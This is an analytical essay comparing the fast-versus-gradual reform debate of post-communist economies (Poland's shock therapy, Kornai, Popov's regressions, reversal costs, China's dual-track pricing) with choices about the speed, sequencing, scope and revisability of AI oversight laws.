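# Fast or Gradual Institution Building for AI Oversight: Lessons from Post-Communist Transitions

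## The choice after communism and the choice about AI

Between 1989 and 1991, the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe fell and the Soviet Union broke up. More than twenty-five countries with centrally planned economies then had to build market institutions quickly, with little knowledge of what would work. Economists disagreed about how to do it. Advocates of shock therapy wanted to free prices and trade, stabilize the currency and privatize as fast as possible, largely at once. Advocates of gradualism wanted to introduce reforms in stages, so that the results of early reforms could guide later ones or build support for them.

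Governments now face a choice about artificial intelligence that resembles the one post-communist governments faced. They can set comprehensive rules early, or add rules gradually while people are still learning what the technology does. The post-communist transitions left a large record of institution building under time pressure and with incomplete knowledge. How much governments can learn from this record about AI depends on first separating several questions that the phrase "fast or gradual" combines.

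### The planned economy

In a planned economy the state owns nearly all firms and decides what they make. In the Soviet Union a planning committee, Gosplan, set each enterprise's production targets and allotted it materials and labour. Officials fixed prices and wages, and the state kept a monopoly on foreign trade. A factory director who needed steel applied for an allotment instead of shopping around, and the price mattered little to him.

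David Lipton, an American economist who advised the Polish reformers and later became deputy head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), recalled in *Building Market Economies in Europe* (2014) that he sat in on a meeting at the Polish finance ministry in 1989. At the meeting, 25 officials were deciding how far to move each controlled price that month. He left after two hours, while they were working through wood products.

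The World Bank's *World Development Report 1996* credits the system with industrialization, relatively equal incomes, and basic schooling, health care, housing and jobs for whole populations. But on official estimates, Soviet output growth slowed from 10 percent a year in the 1950s to 7 percent in the 1960s, 5 percent in the 1970s and just under 2 percent in the 1980s. Output shrank in 1990. The quality of goods also fell behind. By 1990 a Soviet car sold in Finland for about a third of the price of a similar Western car. Many firms subtracted value, meaning that their inputs would have sold for more on world markets than the goods they produced.

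The usual explanation is that planners could not get enough information. In a market, buyers and sellers learn from a rising price that something has become scarce, but planners had to gather such facts themselves from millions of places. Incentives made this worse. In *What Are the Lessons from Post-Communist Transitions?* (2013), the economist Dalibor Roháč points out that factory managers bargained with the planners and got more inputs or easier targets by understating what their plants could do.

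### The collapse

In 1986 the Soviet leadership began to loosen political controls and give enterprises more autonomy, while still subsidizing them. Wages rose faster than official prices. The budget deficit reached 11 percent of national output by 1988 and, by the World Bank's estimate, 28 percent in 1991. Governments across the bloc covered such deficits mostly by printing money. Because prices were fixed and shops had little to sell, people accumulated cash they could not spend. This "monetary overhang" threatened to cause inflation as soon as governments freed prices.

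The political order collapsed at the same time. In Poland, the trade union movement Solidarity won a sweeping election victory in 1989, and the Berlin Wall fell that November. *25 Years of Transition*, an IMF history (Roaf, Atoyan and colleagues, 2014), describes the political landscape at the end of 1991 as unrecognizable from three years before. The Soviet Union had dissolved into fifteen states, and Yugoslavia was breaking up. The planned trading system also broke down, and trade among its member countries and between the Soviet republics fell by 70 percent. Factories had often depended on a single supplier in what was now another country, and that supplier now wanted hard currency or had stopped producing.

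### What the new governments had to build

Economists agreed fairly early on the main ingredients. The IMF's *Transition Economies* (2000) lists four:

- liberalization, which means letting markets set most prices and lowering trade barriers;
- stabilization, which means bringing inflation under control;
- restructuring firms and moving them into private hands;
- legal and institutional reform.

Advisers expected the first two to go quickly, along with the sale of small shops and workshops. They expected large-scale privatization and legal reform to take longer.

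A government can free prices by decree, but private ownership of a steelworks depends on many institutions. Company law has to settle who controls the firm and what its managers owe the shareholders. Buyers need reliable accounts, creditors need a bankruptcy procedure, and courts have to enforce contracts even against well-connected opponents. Banks have to learn to judge borrowers, and regulators have to police monopolies and the sale of shares. Western countries built these institutions over generations, while the new governments had to build them as they sold firms at an unprecedented rate. By the World Bank's count, the transition economies privatized more than 30,000 large and medium-sized enterprises in five years, compared with fewer than 7,000 in the rest of the world between 1980 and 1991.

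Roaf and colleagues concede that no one at the IMF or anywhere else knew for sure how to create a market economy from scratch, and that the IMF's early programs involved a good deal of learning by doing. British experts came to explain how Margaret Thatcher's government had privatized, but Lipton points out that Britain had sold a limited number of large firms inside one of the world's most stable legal systems, whereas the Eastern Europeans had to transfer most of their economies in what was largely a "legal vacuum".

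Some reforms were far quicker than others, mostly because they required less state capacity, meaning the staff, skill, information, money and independence that a state needs to carry out its own rules. The World Bank found that reformers could open markets and abolish exchange controls almost immediately, while legal and financial systems took years or even decades. Jeffrey Sachs, the economist most closely identified with rapid reform, made the same distinction ten years after the revolutions in *No Velvet Transition*. He wrote that markets responded fast where a change in the law was enough, but that quick reform often disappointed where the new law depended on working state institutions. His main example was rushed privatization. This concession carries weight because Sachs advocated speed. Roháč, who also defends the rapid reformers, adds that even a well-drafted statute depends on judges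 and lawyers able to apply it. Many new states lacked such people at first. After 1992 the IMF found that most of the new states could not meet its normal lending standards, and in 1993 it set up a separate lending facility to support them while they built up the capacity to do so.

The debate also relies throughout on the idea of institutional lock-in, the tendency of an arrangement to become harder to change as interests, habits and investments come to depend on it. Rapid reformers hoped to use lock-in by putting a critical mass of changes in place before the old ministries and enterprises could recover and reverse them. Their critics, as Roháč summarizes them, feared that a big bang could lock a country permanently into a bad arrangement. Which side was right in a given case depends on whether the arrangement that lasted was a good one, and people in 1990 could only guess at that.

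### What an oversight regime for AI contains

An oversight regime consists of the laws, agencies, standards and powers by which a state supervises those who develop and use AI. Developers have duties, such as testing a model before release, publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. Standards define an adequate test. Outside auditors or government laboratories run their own tests, and an agency collects the results and looks for breaches. Sanctions range from fines to the loss of a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), discusses three ways to secure compliance: voluntary certification, a regulator with powers to detect and penalize breaches, and a licence that developers must hold. Lawmakers must also decide whom to cover, often by setting a threshold, such as the amount of computation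 used to train a model or the number of its users. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes seven stages at which a law can intervene, from chip designers to end users. It also reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems.

The dispute over timing is older than modern AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects, and hardest once the effects are clear. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. The difficulty of steering a technology late is a case of lock-in. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) notes, Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless. He recommended governance that adapts to new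 evidence.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes much the same bind as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In one of the report's examples, some current rules attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since found that they can also raise a model's abilities by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not account for. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that major legislation typically takes years while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, a mismatch that legal scholars call the "pacing problem".

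The case for acting early rests partly on a story about the internet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, recounts how engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program got into 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The student was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and as the network passed into commercial use they became too deeply embedded to remove. The story supports building in safety early, but it is weaker support for any particular early law, because the arrangement that locked in was a technical design that no legislature had written.

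According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), early action on a technology is easy but uncertain. Changing the technology is easy while few people depend on it, but passing a law early is much less so. In September 2026, Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found members of Congress under growing pressure to act but with little agreement on what to do. That same month, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that there was almost no chance left of action before the midterm elections. Reformers in 1989 also worried that they had limited time to act. Many thought this was reason enough to hurry, because the old regime's defenders were in disarray and nobody knew for how long.

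State capacity also matters here. Bengio and colleagues report that some public institutions struggle to build the technical skill to engage with AI research, and that developers hold information outsiders lack, such as internal test results. Soviet planners relied on factory managers for the figures they used to set the managers' targets. AI regulators rely on developers in a somewhat similar way, although nobody expects regulators to run the firms.

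### Four questions in one

The question of whether to regulate AI fast or gradually may be about speed, sequencing, scope or revisability. Speed is how soon the state adopts its rules once it has decided to act. Sequencing is the order in which the parts of the rules take effect. Scope is how much of AI the rules cover at the start. Revisability is how easily a later government or agency can change or repeal them.

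An invented law shows that the answers can differ. Suppose a parliament passes an AI Safety Act four months after the first draft. The Act covers all frontier developers and every organization that uses AI in decisions about health, jobs, credit or liberty. In the first year it demands only incident reports. Audits start in the second year, licences and fines in the third. The technical thresholds sit in an annex that the agency can rewrite at ninety days' notice, and the whole Act lapses after six years unless parliament renews it. So the Act is quick and broad, but it also arrives in stages and is easy to amend, and either camp could claim it. Parliament could also have changed any one of the four features and left the other three alone:

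| | The Act as passed | The Act with only this feature changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Four months from draft to vote | Five years of hearings, then the same text |
| Sequencing | Reports, then audits, then licences and fines | Licences and fines, then audits, then reports |
| Scope | Frontier developers and all high-stakes users | Frontier developers only |
| Revisability | Agency can rewrite thresholds; Act lapses after six years | Thresholds fixed in the Act; two-thirds majority to amend; no expiry |

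These changes have quite different consequences. If the order were reversed, for example, the agency would spend its first year ruling on licence applications without any incident reports. That would be a serious defect, but "too fast" would describe it poorly, because the slow version of the Act could have the same defect.

In practice, the four affect one another. A broad law gives more firms a reason to build departments and products around it, and those firms will resist changes that the annex formally allows. This lock-in is the main reason a law can be harder to revise in practice than its text suggests. A law that passes in four months also leaves little time to hire the people who must enforce it.

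The same distinctions apply to the post-communist reforms. Roaf and colleagues find that countries reformed at very different speeds but tended to follow the same sequence, with prices and trade first and competition policy and the governance of firms last. China's reforms were narrower in scope at first, covering mostly the rural economy in 1978 and extending to the cities by 1984. Some reforms were also easier to revise than others. A government that regrets freeing the price of bread can restore the control within a month, but if it regrets giving away an oil company, it has to contend with an owner who has money and lawyers.

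The 1990s offer better evidence on some of the four than on others. Economists argued most about speed, and countries varied enough in it to invite comparison. However, the World Bank held that the collapse had left most of Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union with no gradual option, in which case their speed was hardly a choice. The broad order of reforms varied less, so comparing countries reveals less about it, except where governments differed, such as over how soon to privatize large firms. The evidence on scope comes largely from China, which was very different from these countries. The evidence on revisability has to come from what later governments found hard to undo.

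Scholars have rarely compared post-communist reform with AI oversight at any length. Even Bommasani and colleagues, who argue from history more than most, take their main cases from the internet, tobacco and energy. Applying any finding from the 1990s to AI, whether about Polish prices or Russian oil companies, therefore requires a separate argument.

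## The dispute over speed and what the growth record shows

Economists first argued about the speed of reform from theory, and they still disagreed once they had output figures from more than two dozen countries. Poland matters to both stages of the dispute because its government reformed early and very quickly.

### Poland in January 1990

In the second half of 1989 Poland had both shortages and near-hyperinflation, according to *Polish Hyperinflation And Stabilization 1989-1990* (Kolodko 1991). A government led by Solidarity took office that September. *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity* (Lipton and Sachs 1989), written by the movement's American advisers, had called for "a sudden and comprehensive jump to a market economy" and promised stable prices within months. On January 1, 1990 the government launched a program drawn up by Leszek Balcerowicz, the deputy prime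 minister, and his team. It freed most prices, made the currency convertible and tightened credit and the budget.

The program started from excess demand, the surplus of money over goods at fixed prices. Lipton and Sachs (1990), in *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe*, used a small model to show why ending this would look worse in the statistics than it felt. Suppose shops stock 100 loaves at an official price of 1 zloty, and customers have 125 zlotys. Traders queue for the bread and resell it at 1.25, the price at which the money just buys all the loaves. In the model, queueing continues until the time lost is worth as much as the gap between money and goods, here 20 loaves. When the government frees the price, it rises to 1.25 and measured real income falls by a fifth, from 125 loaves to 100. Yet people eat as much bread as before and no longer lose time queueing. One Warsaw editor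 told a journalist that paying for petrol made him cry, but he had been euphoric the first time he filled up without a wait.

However, the model holds output fixed, whereas Polish output fell. According to the dates in Popov's *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, the recession lasted two years in Poland, three to four elsewhere in Central Europe and about five in the Baltic states. Polish unemployment reached the high teens.

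The program, the best-known case of shock therapy, was also less sudden than its reputation suggests. It moved very fast on prices and money but slowly on large state firms, partly by design and partly because of politics. Lipton and Sachs put ending excess demand first, along with free prices and free trade. Privatization came third, and they expected it to take many years. Two years later, Sachs (1992), in *The Economic Transformation of Eastern Europe*, complained that organized interest groups had already slowed privatization down.

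### The case for speed

The political argument for haste was that a new government can do hard things only at the start. Lipton and Sachs had watched fragile democracies in Latin America run into economic crises in the 1980s and voters there readily turn to politicians who promised a painless way out. They feared a communist comeback less than paralysis, with workers, managers and officials in declining industries joining forces to block every adjustment. Iwasaki and Suzuki (2014) report in *Radicalism versus Gradualism*, their survey of the debate, that Balcerowicz also wanted to make reform irreversible, provided a country met some minimum conditions.

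A second premise was complementarity, meaning that one reform works well only if another is also in place. Lipton and Sachs called the transition a "seamless web". A government cannot tell which factories should close until prices reflect supply and demand, which they do poorly when there is too much money for the goods available. Tight monetary policy, in turn, will not move workers and machines to better uses unless new firms are allowed to open and bankrupt ones can close.

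Communist governments had already tried partial reforms several times, and Roháč also argues that people would not have believed in another round, especially one that left the old elite's privileges in place.

Those privileges were often worth a lot of money. In the late communist years, Polish and Hungarian managers set up private firms, sold them scarce state goods at the official price, and resold the goods at the black-market price. They could profit this way for as long as both prices existed. Anders Åslund, a Swedish economist and a leading advocate of fast reform, argued in 1996 with Peter Boone and Simon Johnson that the communist elites had accepted capitalism and mainly wanted to stay on top, and delay gave them time to arrange that.

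Lipton and Sachs also based their case for fast reform on the weakness of the state. The new governments had inherited officials who had spent their working lives on planning. Even where careful regulation was justified in theory, as with monopoly prices, Lipton and Sachs thought it naive to expect these officials to do it well. Free trade, they argued, would discipline monopolists while requiring little of officials.

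Two of these premises are hard to reconcile. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, points out that if reforms need one another, a half-reformed economy works poorly and cannot last, so the country must go forward or back. In that case, it could not get stuck in partial reform. An advocate of speed can reply that partial reform may last because it serves the few who run the system very well, even if it works badly for the country. But that reply depends on the insiders' power, not on whether the reforms need one another.

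### The case for steps

In Roland's account, the gradualists' starting point was that reformers could see that Western capitalism worked but did not know which combination of ingredients made it work, or how well those ingredients would work elsewhere. He calls this aggregate uncertainty, meaning that no one could tell in advance whether the whole economy would do very well or very badly. Roland admits that he presents the gradualist view with a decade of hindsight, while he describes the rival view mostly as it stood in 1990.

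Peter Murrell, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought that firms and officials knew how to get things done with their existing suppliers, habits and contacts, and that sweeping these away would destroy local knowledge that no law could replace. He wanted to let a new private sector grow under new rules while the old state sector continued for a time under the old ones. Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, stressed the social damage of haste in Russia and argued for slower liberalization with more attention to institutions. But he accepted that governments had to stabilize their finances first, so the two sides disagreed less than the tone of their dispute implied.

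Gradualists also feared that haste would lock in a bad arrangement, and economists' formal case for waiting builds on this point. Roland proposed beginning with reforms likely to please most voters. Once people had gains to lose, they would accept harder measures to keep them. On this view, complementarity between reforms helps the gradualist because it makes stopping after the first ones unattractive.

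Roháč finds this advice hard to use. A finance minister in 1990 could free a price or cut a subsidy, but could not easily tell which reforms would be popular. One study found that pensioners, whom most people considered the main victims, gained the most. Roháč also uses the gradualists' argument from ignorance against them. If nobody can know which legal rules a complex market will need until people start trading in it, then nobody can write all those rules first. This seems right, and it counts against waiting for complete institutions, though not against trying reforms on a small scale.

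### A speed for each reform

The Hungarian economist János Kornai published the first comprehensive set of proposals for the transition. Looking back on them a decade later in *Ten Years After The Road to a Free Economy*, Kornai (2001) called the choice between shock therapy and gradualism "a false dichotomy" because it measured everything by speed. He wrote that each part of the process "has its own appropriate speed".

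He still favoured acting at once on stabilization, and praised Poland for doing so in 1990. Hungary's politicians put off the same step until 1995, when the country was close to financial collapse, and he says most experts agree that the delay made it more costly. He faulted himself for focusing too much on what a single package could achieve. A government can raise tax rates overnight, but it needs years to build a tax system that brings in money reliably. He also admitted that he had not foreseen the deep recession.

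He thought that changing ownership hastily had done harm. He preferred to let new private firms grow from below, sell state firms to outsiders at a real price, and let hopeless ones go bankrupt. The alternative was to give state property away fast, often through voucher privatization, in which citizens receive vouchers they can exchange for shares in state firms. By 1998, output per worker was 36 percent above its 1989 level in Hungary and 29 percent above in Poland, the two countries closest to his preferred method. It was up only 6 percent in the Czech Republic, which relied on vouchers, and down 33 percent in Russia, which combined vouchers with large transfers to managers.

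Four countries are too few to prove much, and Kornai concedes that bad macroeconomic policy also hurt the Czechs. His measure, output per worker, also rises when firms lay people off. He regards those layoffs as overdue after decades of overstaffing, but the people laid off may not have counted them as success. Still, the comparison shows that ranking whole countries by speed hides the differences that may have mattered most. Poland was fast on money and slow on ownership, Hungary was slow on both, and the Czechs were fast on both.

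### The twenty-five-year comparison

The strongest recent case for speed nevertheless rests on such a ranking. *25 Years of Reforms in Ex-Communist Countries* (Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy 2016) concluded that early and rapid reformers far outperformed gradual ones. It was published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets. Most of its figures come from the World Bank, the United Nations and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), so Cato's role is no reason to dismiss them, but it is a reason to look at how the study sorted the countries.

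They used an EBRD index that runs from 1, for a rigid planned economy, to 4.3, for the standards of an industrialized market economy. A country counted as a rapid reformer if its score rose by at least one point in the first three to four years. Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia qualified. The authors added the three Baltic states, which had started later, and Croatia and Slovenia, which had begun from a less centralized system and caught up by 1995. For most outcomes they then compared regional averages:

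| Group | Foreign investment per head, 1989–2012 (US$) | Income inequality (Gini), 1988–92 / 1993 / 2010 | Human Development Index, 1990 / 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central Europe | 5,672 | 0.22 / 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 0.84 |
| Baltic states | 7,012 | 0.25 / 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.83 |
| Southeastern Europe | 3,400 | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
| Ex-Soviet, gradual reforms | 1,979 | 0.27 / 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
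| Ex-Soviet, limited reforms | 1,888 | 0.25 / no figure / 0.35 | 0.70 (1995) / 0.72 |

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The Human Development Index combines income, education and life expectancy. The groups ranked in a similar order on income per head. The share of people living on less than two dollars a day peaked at over 40 percent in both ex-Soviet groups but stayed very low elsewhere.

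The evidence counts against the prediction that fast reform would cause the most suffering. Countries that moved quickly had shorter recessions and less poverty. They also built better institutions, although institutions lagged behind liberalization everywhere. In 2010 the Baltic states scored the maximum 4.3 for liberalization but 3.54 for institutional development.

The evidence that inequality rose far more among gradual and lagging reformers is weaker than the paper suggests. Its figures support the claim for 1993, but from the start of the transition to 2010, the Gini coefficient rose by 0.07 in the gradual ex-Soviet group, 0.08 in Central Europe and 0.11 in the Baltic states. By 2010, the Baltics were the most unequal group in the paper's table.

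Belarus, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan also fit the theory badly. They reformed least, yet their economies did slightly better than those of the gradual reformers. Havrylyshyn and colleagues mention Turkmen gas and Russian subsidies to Belarus worth 10 to 20 percent of its output, but admit that the puzzle remains. They also admit that a correlation between early reform and later income does not prove that one caused the other. For evidence of causation, they rely on earlier statistical studies, including one by IMF economists in 1996, which found that reform had a strong effect on growth.

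### Popov's regressions

Popov, an economist at Moscow's New Economic School, asked whether speed still mattered after accounting for countries' starting conditions. He compared 28 countries, including China, Vietnam and Mongolia, and tried to explain each one's 1996 output as a share of its 1989 output. For China he used the years from 1979, when its reforms began. His measure of initial distortions added up excess military spending, a lopsided industrial structure and trade that existed only because planners had ordered it.

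In Popov's analysis, distortions in the old economy, income in 1987, inflation and the strength of the rule of law relative to democracy together accounted for 83 percent of the variation in output. The share rose to 91 percent when he added war and the fall in government revenue. An index of liberalization added nothing to the explanation in either case. Popov concluded that output had collapsed mainly where the old economy was most distorted and where the state could no longer collect taxes or enforce its own rules.

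He illustrated the harm of moving too fast with a numerical example. Suppose a fifth of a country's economy cannot survive at market prices, and the country invests a tenth of its output each year in the viable part, where every three units of new capital add one unit of annual output. If the unviable part closes at once, output takes seven years to recover. If the unviable part shrinks by 30 percent a year, the recession is milder and lasts about five years. If it shrinks by 10 percent a year, output never falls. The lesson is that a country should not close old plants much faster than it can build new ones. But advocates of speed rejected two of the example's assumptions: that the state can manage an orderly decline, and that owners of unviable plants will not use the time to lobby for their survival.

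Popov also claimed that early liberalization made the slump worse. Because a slump can itself delay liberalization, he used only the part of liberalization that a country's level of democracy could predict. With this method, one more point on the liberalization index was associated with output about a sixth lower in 1996. The method works only if democracy affected output solely through liberalization, yet Popov himself argues that democracy without the rule of law damaged output directly, by weakening the state. His claim of harm is therefore much less reliable than his finding that early liberalization made no visible difference.

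For the recovery, by contrast, Popov found that countries that liberalized further grew faster. Between 1995 and 2005, an extra point on the index was associated with additional growth equal to 26 to 29 percent of 1995 output. So Popov, whom Iwasaki and Suzuki count among the most tireless gradualists, agrees that freeing markets helped growth but disputes the benefit of doing it early and all at once.

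### Why the dispute survives the data

Both sides draw on fewer than thirty countries, which differ in dozens of ways. Popov estimates six or seven effects from 28 cases in his fullest equations, and some of his tests use only 17. Neighbours also tended to reform alike, so the three Baltic states provide less evidence than three unrelated countries would.

The larger problem is that governments did not choose their speed at random. Distortions were mostly worse in the former Soviet Union than in Eastern Europe. Worse distortions led to deeper slumps, which made further reform harder to push through. Fast reformers would therefore have had somewhat better growth even if speed had no effect. Popov controls for starting conditions, but that helps only with conditions that can be measured, and nobody has a good measure of how competent or honest a new government was.

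The prospect of European Union membership raises the same problem, because it rewarded reform, gave governments a detailed list of what to do, and reassured investors. Havrylyshyn and colleagues answer that the Baltic states entered the accession process only in 1995, after their main reforms, and that foreign money and new export markets came to the region long before any of its countries joined in 2004. But the region's governments were drawn to Europe before the formal process began. In 1990 Lipton and Sachs reported that the new leaders described their aim as a "return to Europe". That aim could have led governments to reform quickly and investors to trust them. Havrylyshyn and colleagues also credit the accession talks with the later improvement in Bulgaria and Romania.

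It is also unclear how to label some countries, above all Russia. Stiglitz treated Russia as a case of reform that went too fast, mainly because of how it privatized. Åslund blamed its troubles on reformers who did too little. Havrylyshyn and colleagues class it as an "aborted big-bang" because opponents soon removed the reformers and reversed some of their work. In the regional averages, however, Russia is one of the nine ex-Soviet gradual reformers, so its failures count against gradualism. Havrylyshyn and colleagues also list Kazakhstan under two different strategies.

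The Asian cases fit neither side's account. China freed prices slowly and Vietnam freed most of them at once in 1989, and both kept growing. Popov credits their strong states, which kept the old institutions until new ones existed. Uzbekistan, among the slowest reformers, lost 18 percent of its output by 1995, while the faster Baltic states lost between 36 and 60 percent. Official figures from regimes like Uzbekistan's deserve some suspicion, though, since Turkmenistan once reported no unemployment.

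The gradualists' best idea, building institutions before liberalizing, was never tested. The Cato Institute study found no country that improved its institutions first. Leaders in Belarus and Uzbekistan said they were doing so, but their institutions did not improve. This weakens the idea as practical advice, since governments can easily use a promise to build institutions first as an excuse for doing nothing. But it is little evidence of what would have happened if a government had sincerely tried.

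The balance of expert opinion does not settle the dispute either. Of the 137 studies that Iwasaki and Suzuki reviewed, 95 favoured gradualism, 29 favoured shock therapy and 13 were neutral. Only 15 used econometrics, so the gradualist majority rests mostly on argument rather than statistical tests. Studies with more empirical content were more likely to favour shock therapy, as were those by authors at think tanks, the IMF and the World Bank. Iwasaki and Suzuki suspect that journals' choices about what to publish may have skewed the record.

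### The speed of AI laws

Neither supporters nor opponents of passing an AI law this year can cite the growth record as proof that moving fast helps or hurts. The effect of speed is too hard to separate from the condition of the countries that chose to move fast.

The content of the reforms also limits the comparison. Fast liberalization mostly meant that the state stopped doing things, such as setting prices and rationing foreign currency, whereas an AI law gives it new duties. This difference reverses one of Lipton and Sachs's arguments. They favoured speed partly because weak ministries could not be trusted with subtle regulation, and free markets required little of them. If an AI agency is weak, the same worry is a reason to begin with duties it can enforce.

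Reformers in 1990 also had a model to copy. Lipton and Sachs could point to a core of institutions that every Western European country shared, from commercial law to independent banks. No country has run an oversight regime for frontier AI long enough for it to serve as one. Roland's warning about uncertainty therefore applies more strongly to AI than it did to Poland, where the goal was at least familiar.

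Kornai's approach applies to AI oversight better than either camp's because he considered each measure separately. Poland's stabilization addressed a harm that was growing by the month with a remedy that economists understood fairly well. Where an AI measure meets both conditions, the Polish case supports moving at once. A duty to report serious incidents might qualify because it needs few staff and regulators in other industries have long experience with such duties. A licence that depends on a test of whether a model is dangerous would qualify only once there is a test that people have reason to trust, even if the need for the licence is just as urgent.

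People may soon repeat the old argument about speed by comparing countries' AI laws. A country that regulates early may also have richer consumers, more capable agencies or fewer AI developers to object. The timing of its law will then be only one possible reason why its companies do well or badly.

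## When it pays to wait and learn

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, formalized the gradualists' argument from uncertainty. In their model, a government can make two reforms together or one after the other. The better choice depends on how much the government would learn from the first reform, how painful it would be to wait, and how hard it would be to reverse course. These factors also matter outside planned economies, so the model is more useful for thinking about AI than any one country's growth rate.

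### A model of reform under uncertainty

The case for gradual reform depends on what people are uncertain about. *Transition*, a set of lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business (AUEB), begins with voters who know how many of them will gain from a reform but not which ones. Suppose 60 percent will gain 1 each and 40 percent will lose 2. Each voter expects to lose 0.2, so they all vote no, even though most would have gained. The slides credit the idea to the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik.

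Under this kind of uncertainty, introducing reforms in steps is never better than introducing them all at once, and sometimes worse. Everyone already knows what the package will do overall, so the first step can only reveal who will win and who will lose.

The result changes under aggregate uncertainty, when nobody knows whether the package as a whole will work. The first reform then provides information about the second. If the first goes well, the government has more reason to continue, and if it goes badly, the government can undo one reform, which is easier than undoing two. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

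The slides split the difference between the two strategies into three parts:

gain from going in steps = option value of early reversal − cost of delay − interim suffering

The cost of delay is what the country loses by getting the full package later. Interim suffering is the loss from living with one reform that works badly without the other. The option value depends on how likely bad news is and how much an early exit would save. If, after bad news, the country would lose 20 by continuing and 5 by undoing the first reform, an early exit saves 15. With a 40 percent chance of such news, the option is worth 6, or somewhat less because the saving comes later. If the country learns nothing from the first reform, the option is worth nothing and waiting brings only the two losses.

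When reforms are complementary, a disappointing first result can lead a country to continue reforming. Nobody in the model wants to stay in a half-reformed economy, so after a bad first year voters choose between going back and completing the reforms. If they would lose 5 by going back and expect to lose 3 from the full package, they complete the reforms.

Reformers who believe in their reforms may welcome this. But it also means that a first step is a poor trial if it is hard to reverse, because people will carry on even when the results suggest they should never have started.

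Dewatripont and Roland also concluded that gradual packages may be easier to start, since voters know they can turn back early. Gradual packages may also attract more investment. A firm that is unsure how reform will turn out has a reason to hold back its money, and Dewatripont and Roland found that gradualism can weaken that reason.

The model assumes that a government will act on bad news. But a minister whose career depends on the first reform may blame a bad year on something else.

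### What a reversal costs

Whether gradualism is worthwhile in practice depends heavily on how much damage reversals do. Merlevede and Schoors (2004), in *Reform, FDI and Economic Growth*, estimated the effect of reversals separately from that of new reforms in 25 transition countries and found that reversals hurt growth immediately. Earlier statistical studies had found that new reforms reduced growth at first and raised it later, but their equations treated a reversal as a reform with a minus sign, so undoing a reform appeared to raise growth briefly. Merlevede and Schoors assumed that reversals would do more damage when they were larger and when the country had already reformed further.

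They then simulated an average country on a fast path and a slow one, both of which reached full reform after eight years. Without a reversal, the fast reformer's output was lower at first but overtook the slow reformer's after four years. In another simulation, the country's score on the EBRD's reform index fell back to 2 out of 4.3 after two years. The fast reformer then lost so much output that it did not catch up within the period they simulated.

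From these paths, Merlevede and Schoors worked out how likely a reversal would have to be before a policymaker should prefer gradualism:

| What the policymaker cares about | Reversal after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output at the end of the transition | 33% | 33% | 31% | 34% |
| Total output over the whole transition | 8% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
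| Total output, with later years counting for less | 2% | 3% | 8% | 16% |

These thresholds are low, so a policymaker who cared about living standards along the way would choose the slower path even if the risk of an early reversal were small. However, the simulation makes two assumptions against the fast reformer that advocates of speed would dispute. It has both countries fall back to the same score, so the fast one falls further. It also gives both the same probability of reversal, whereas Balcerowicz wanted speed partly to make reversal less likely. If he was right, a slow reformer might face a 20 percent risk where a fast one faced 5 percent, and the table does not cover that case.

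The simulation also differs from the theory in what a reversal means. In Dewatripont and Roland's model, a government reverses a reform because it has learned that the reform is bad, which leaves the country better off. In the simulation, a reversal is only a setback on the way to a market economy that the country still wants. Merlevede and Schoors therefore provide decent evidence that mistakes do more harm when a country has moved fast, but they do not measure how much countries learned from moving slowly.

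Merlevede and Schoors's results also suggest why governments find patience difficult. If reforms are not reversed, growth in their simulation turns positive in the fourth year on the fast path and in the sixth on the slow one. In one variant, voters keep only governments that have restored growth by the next election. Gradualists then always lose office, while fast reformers survive if nothing goes wrong.

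### Two prices for the same steel

China's first step, a dual-track system, was designed to leave nobody worse off. The state kept the old plan in force and let a market develop alongside it. Each enterprise still had to deliver a fixed quota at the official price, and the usual buyers could still count on receiving it. The enterprise could sell anything it produced beyond the quota at the market price.

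Suppose a steel mill must deliver 100 tons a month to a tractor factory at 100 yuan a ton, while the market price is 180. If the government frees all prices at once, the factory's monthly bill rises by 8,000 yuan and it may have to close. Under a dual-track reform, the factory still gets its 100 tons at the old price, and the mill can sell anything beyond that at the market price. The mill will therefore produce a 101st ton whenever that ton costs less than 180 yuan to make, as it would in an ordinary market. Lau, Qian and Roland showed in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* that such a reform can be fully efficient and "Pareto-improving", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses.

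In the terms of Dewatripont and Roland's model, the plan track reduces interim suffering, and the market track supplies the information. Officials could see what steel was worth and how managers responded to profit while most of the country's steel still went where the planners sent it. They did not have to abolish the plan either, because if the mill's output doubles and its quota stays at 100 tons, the plan's share of output halves.

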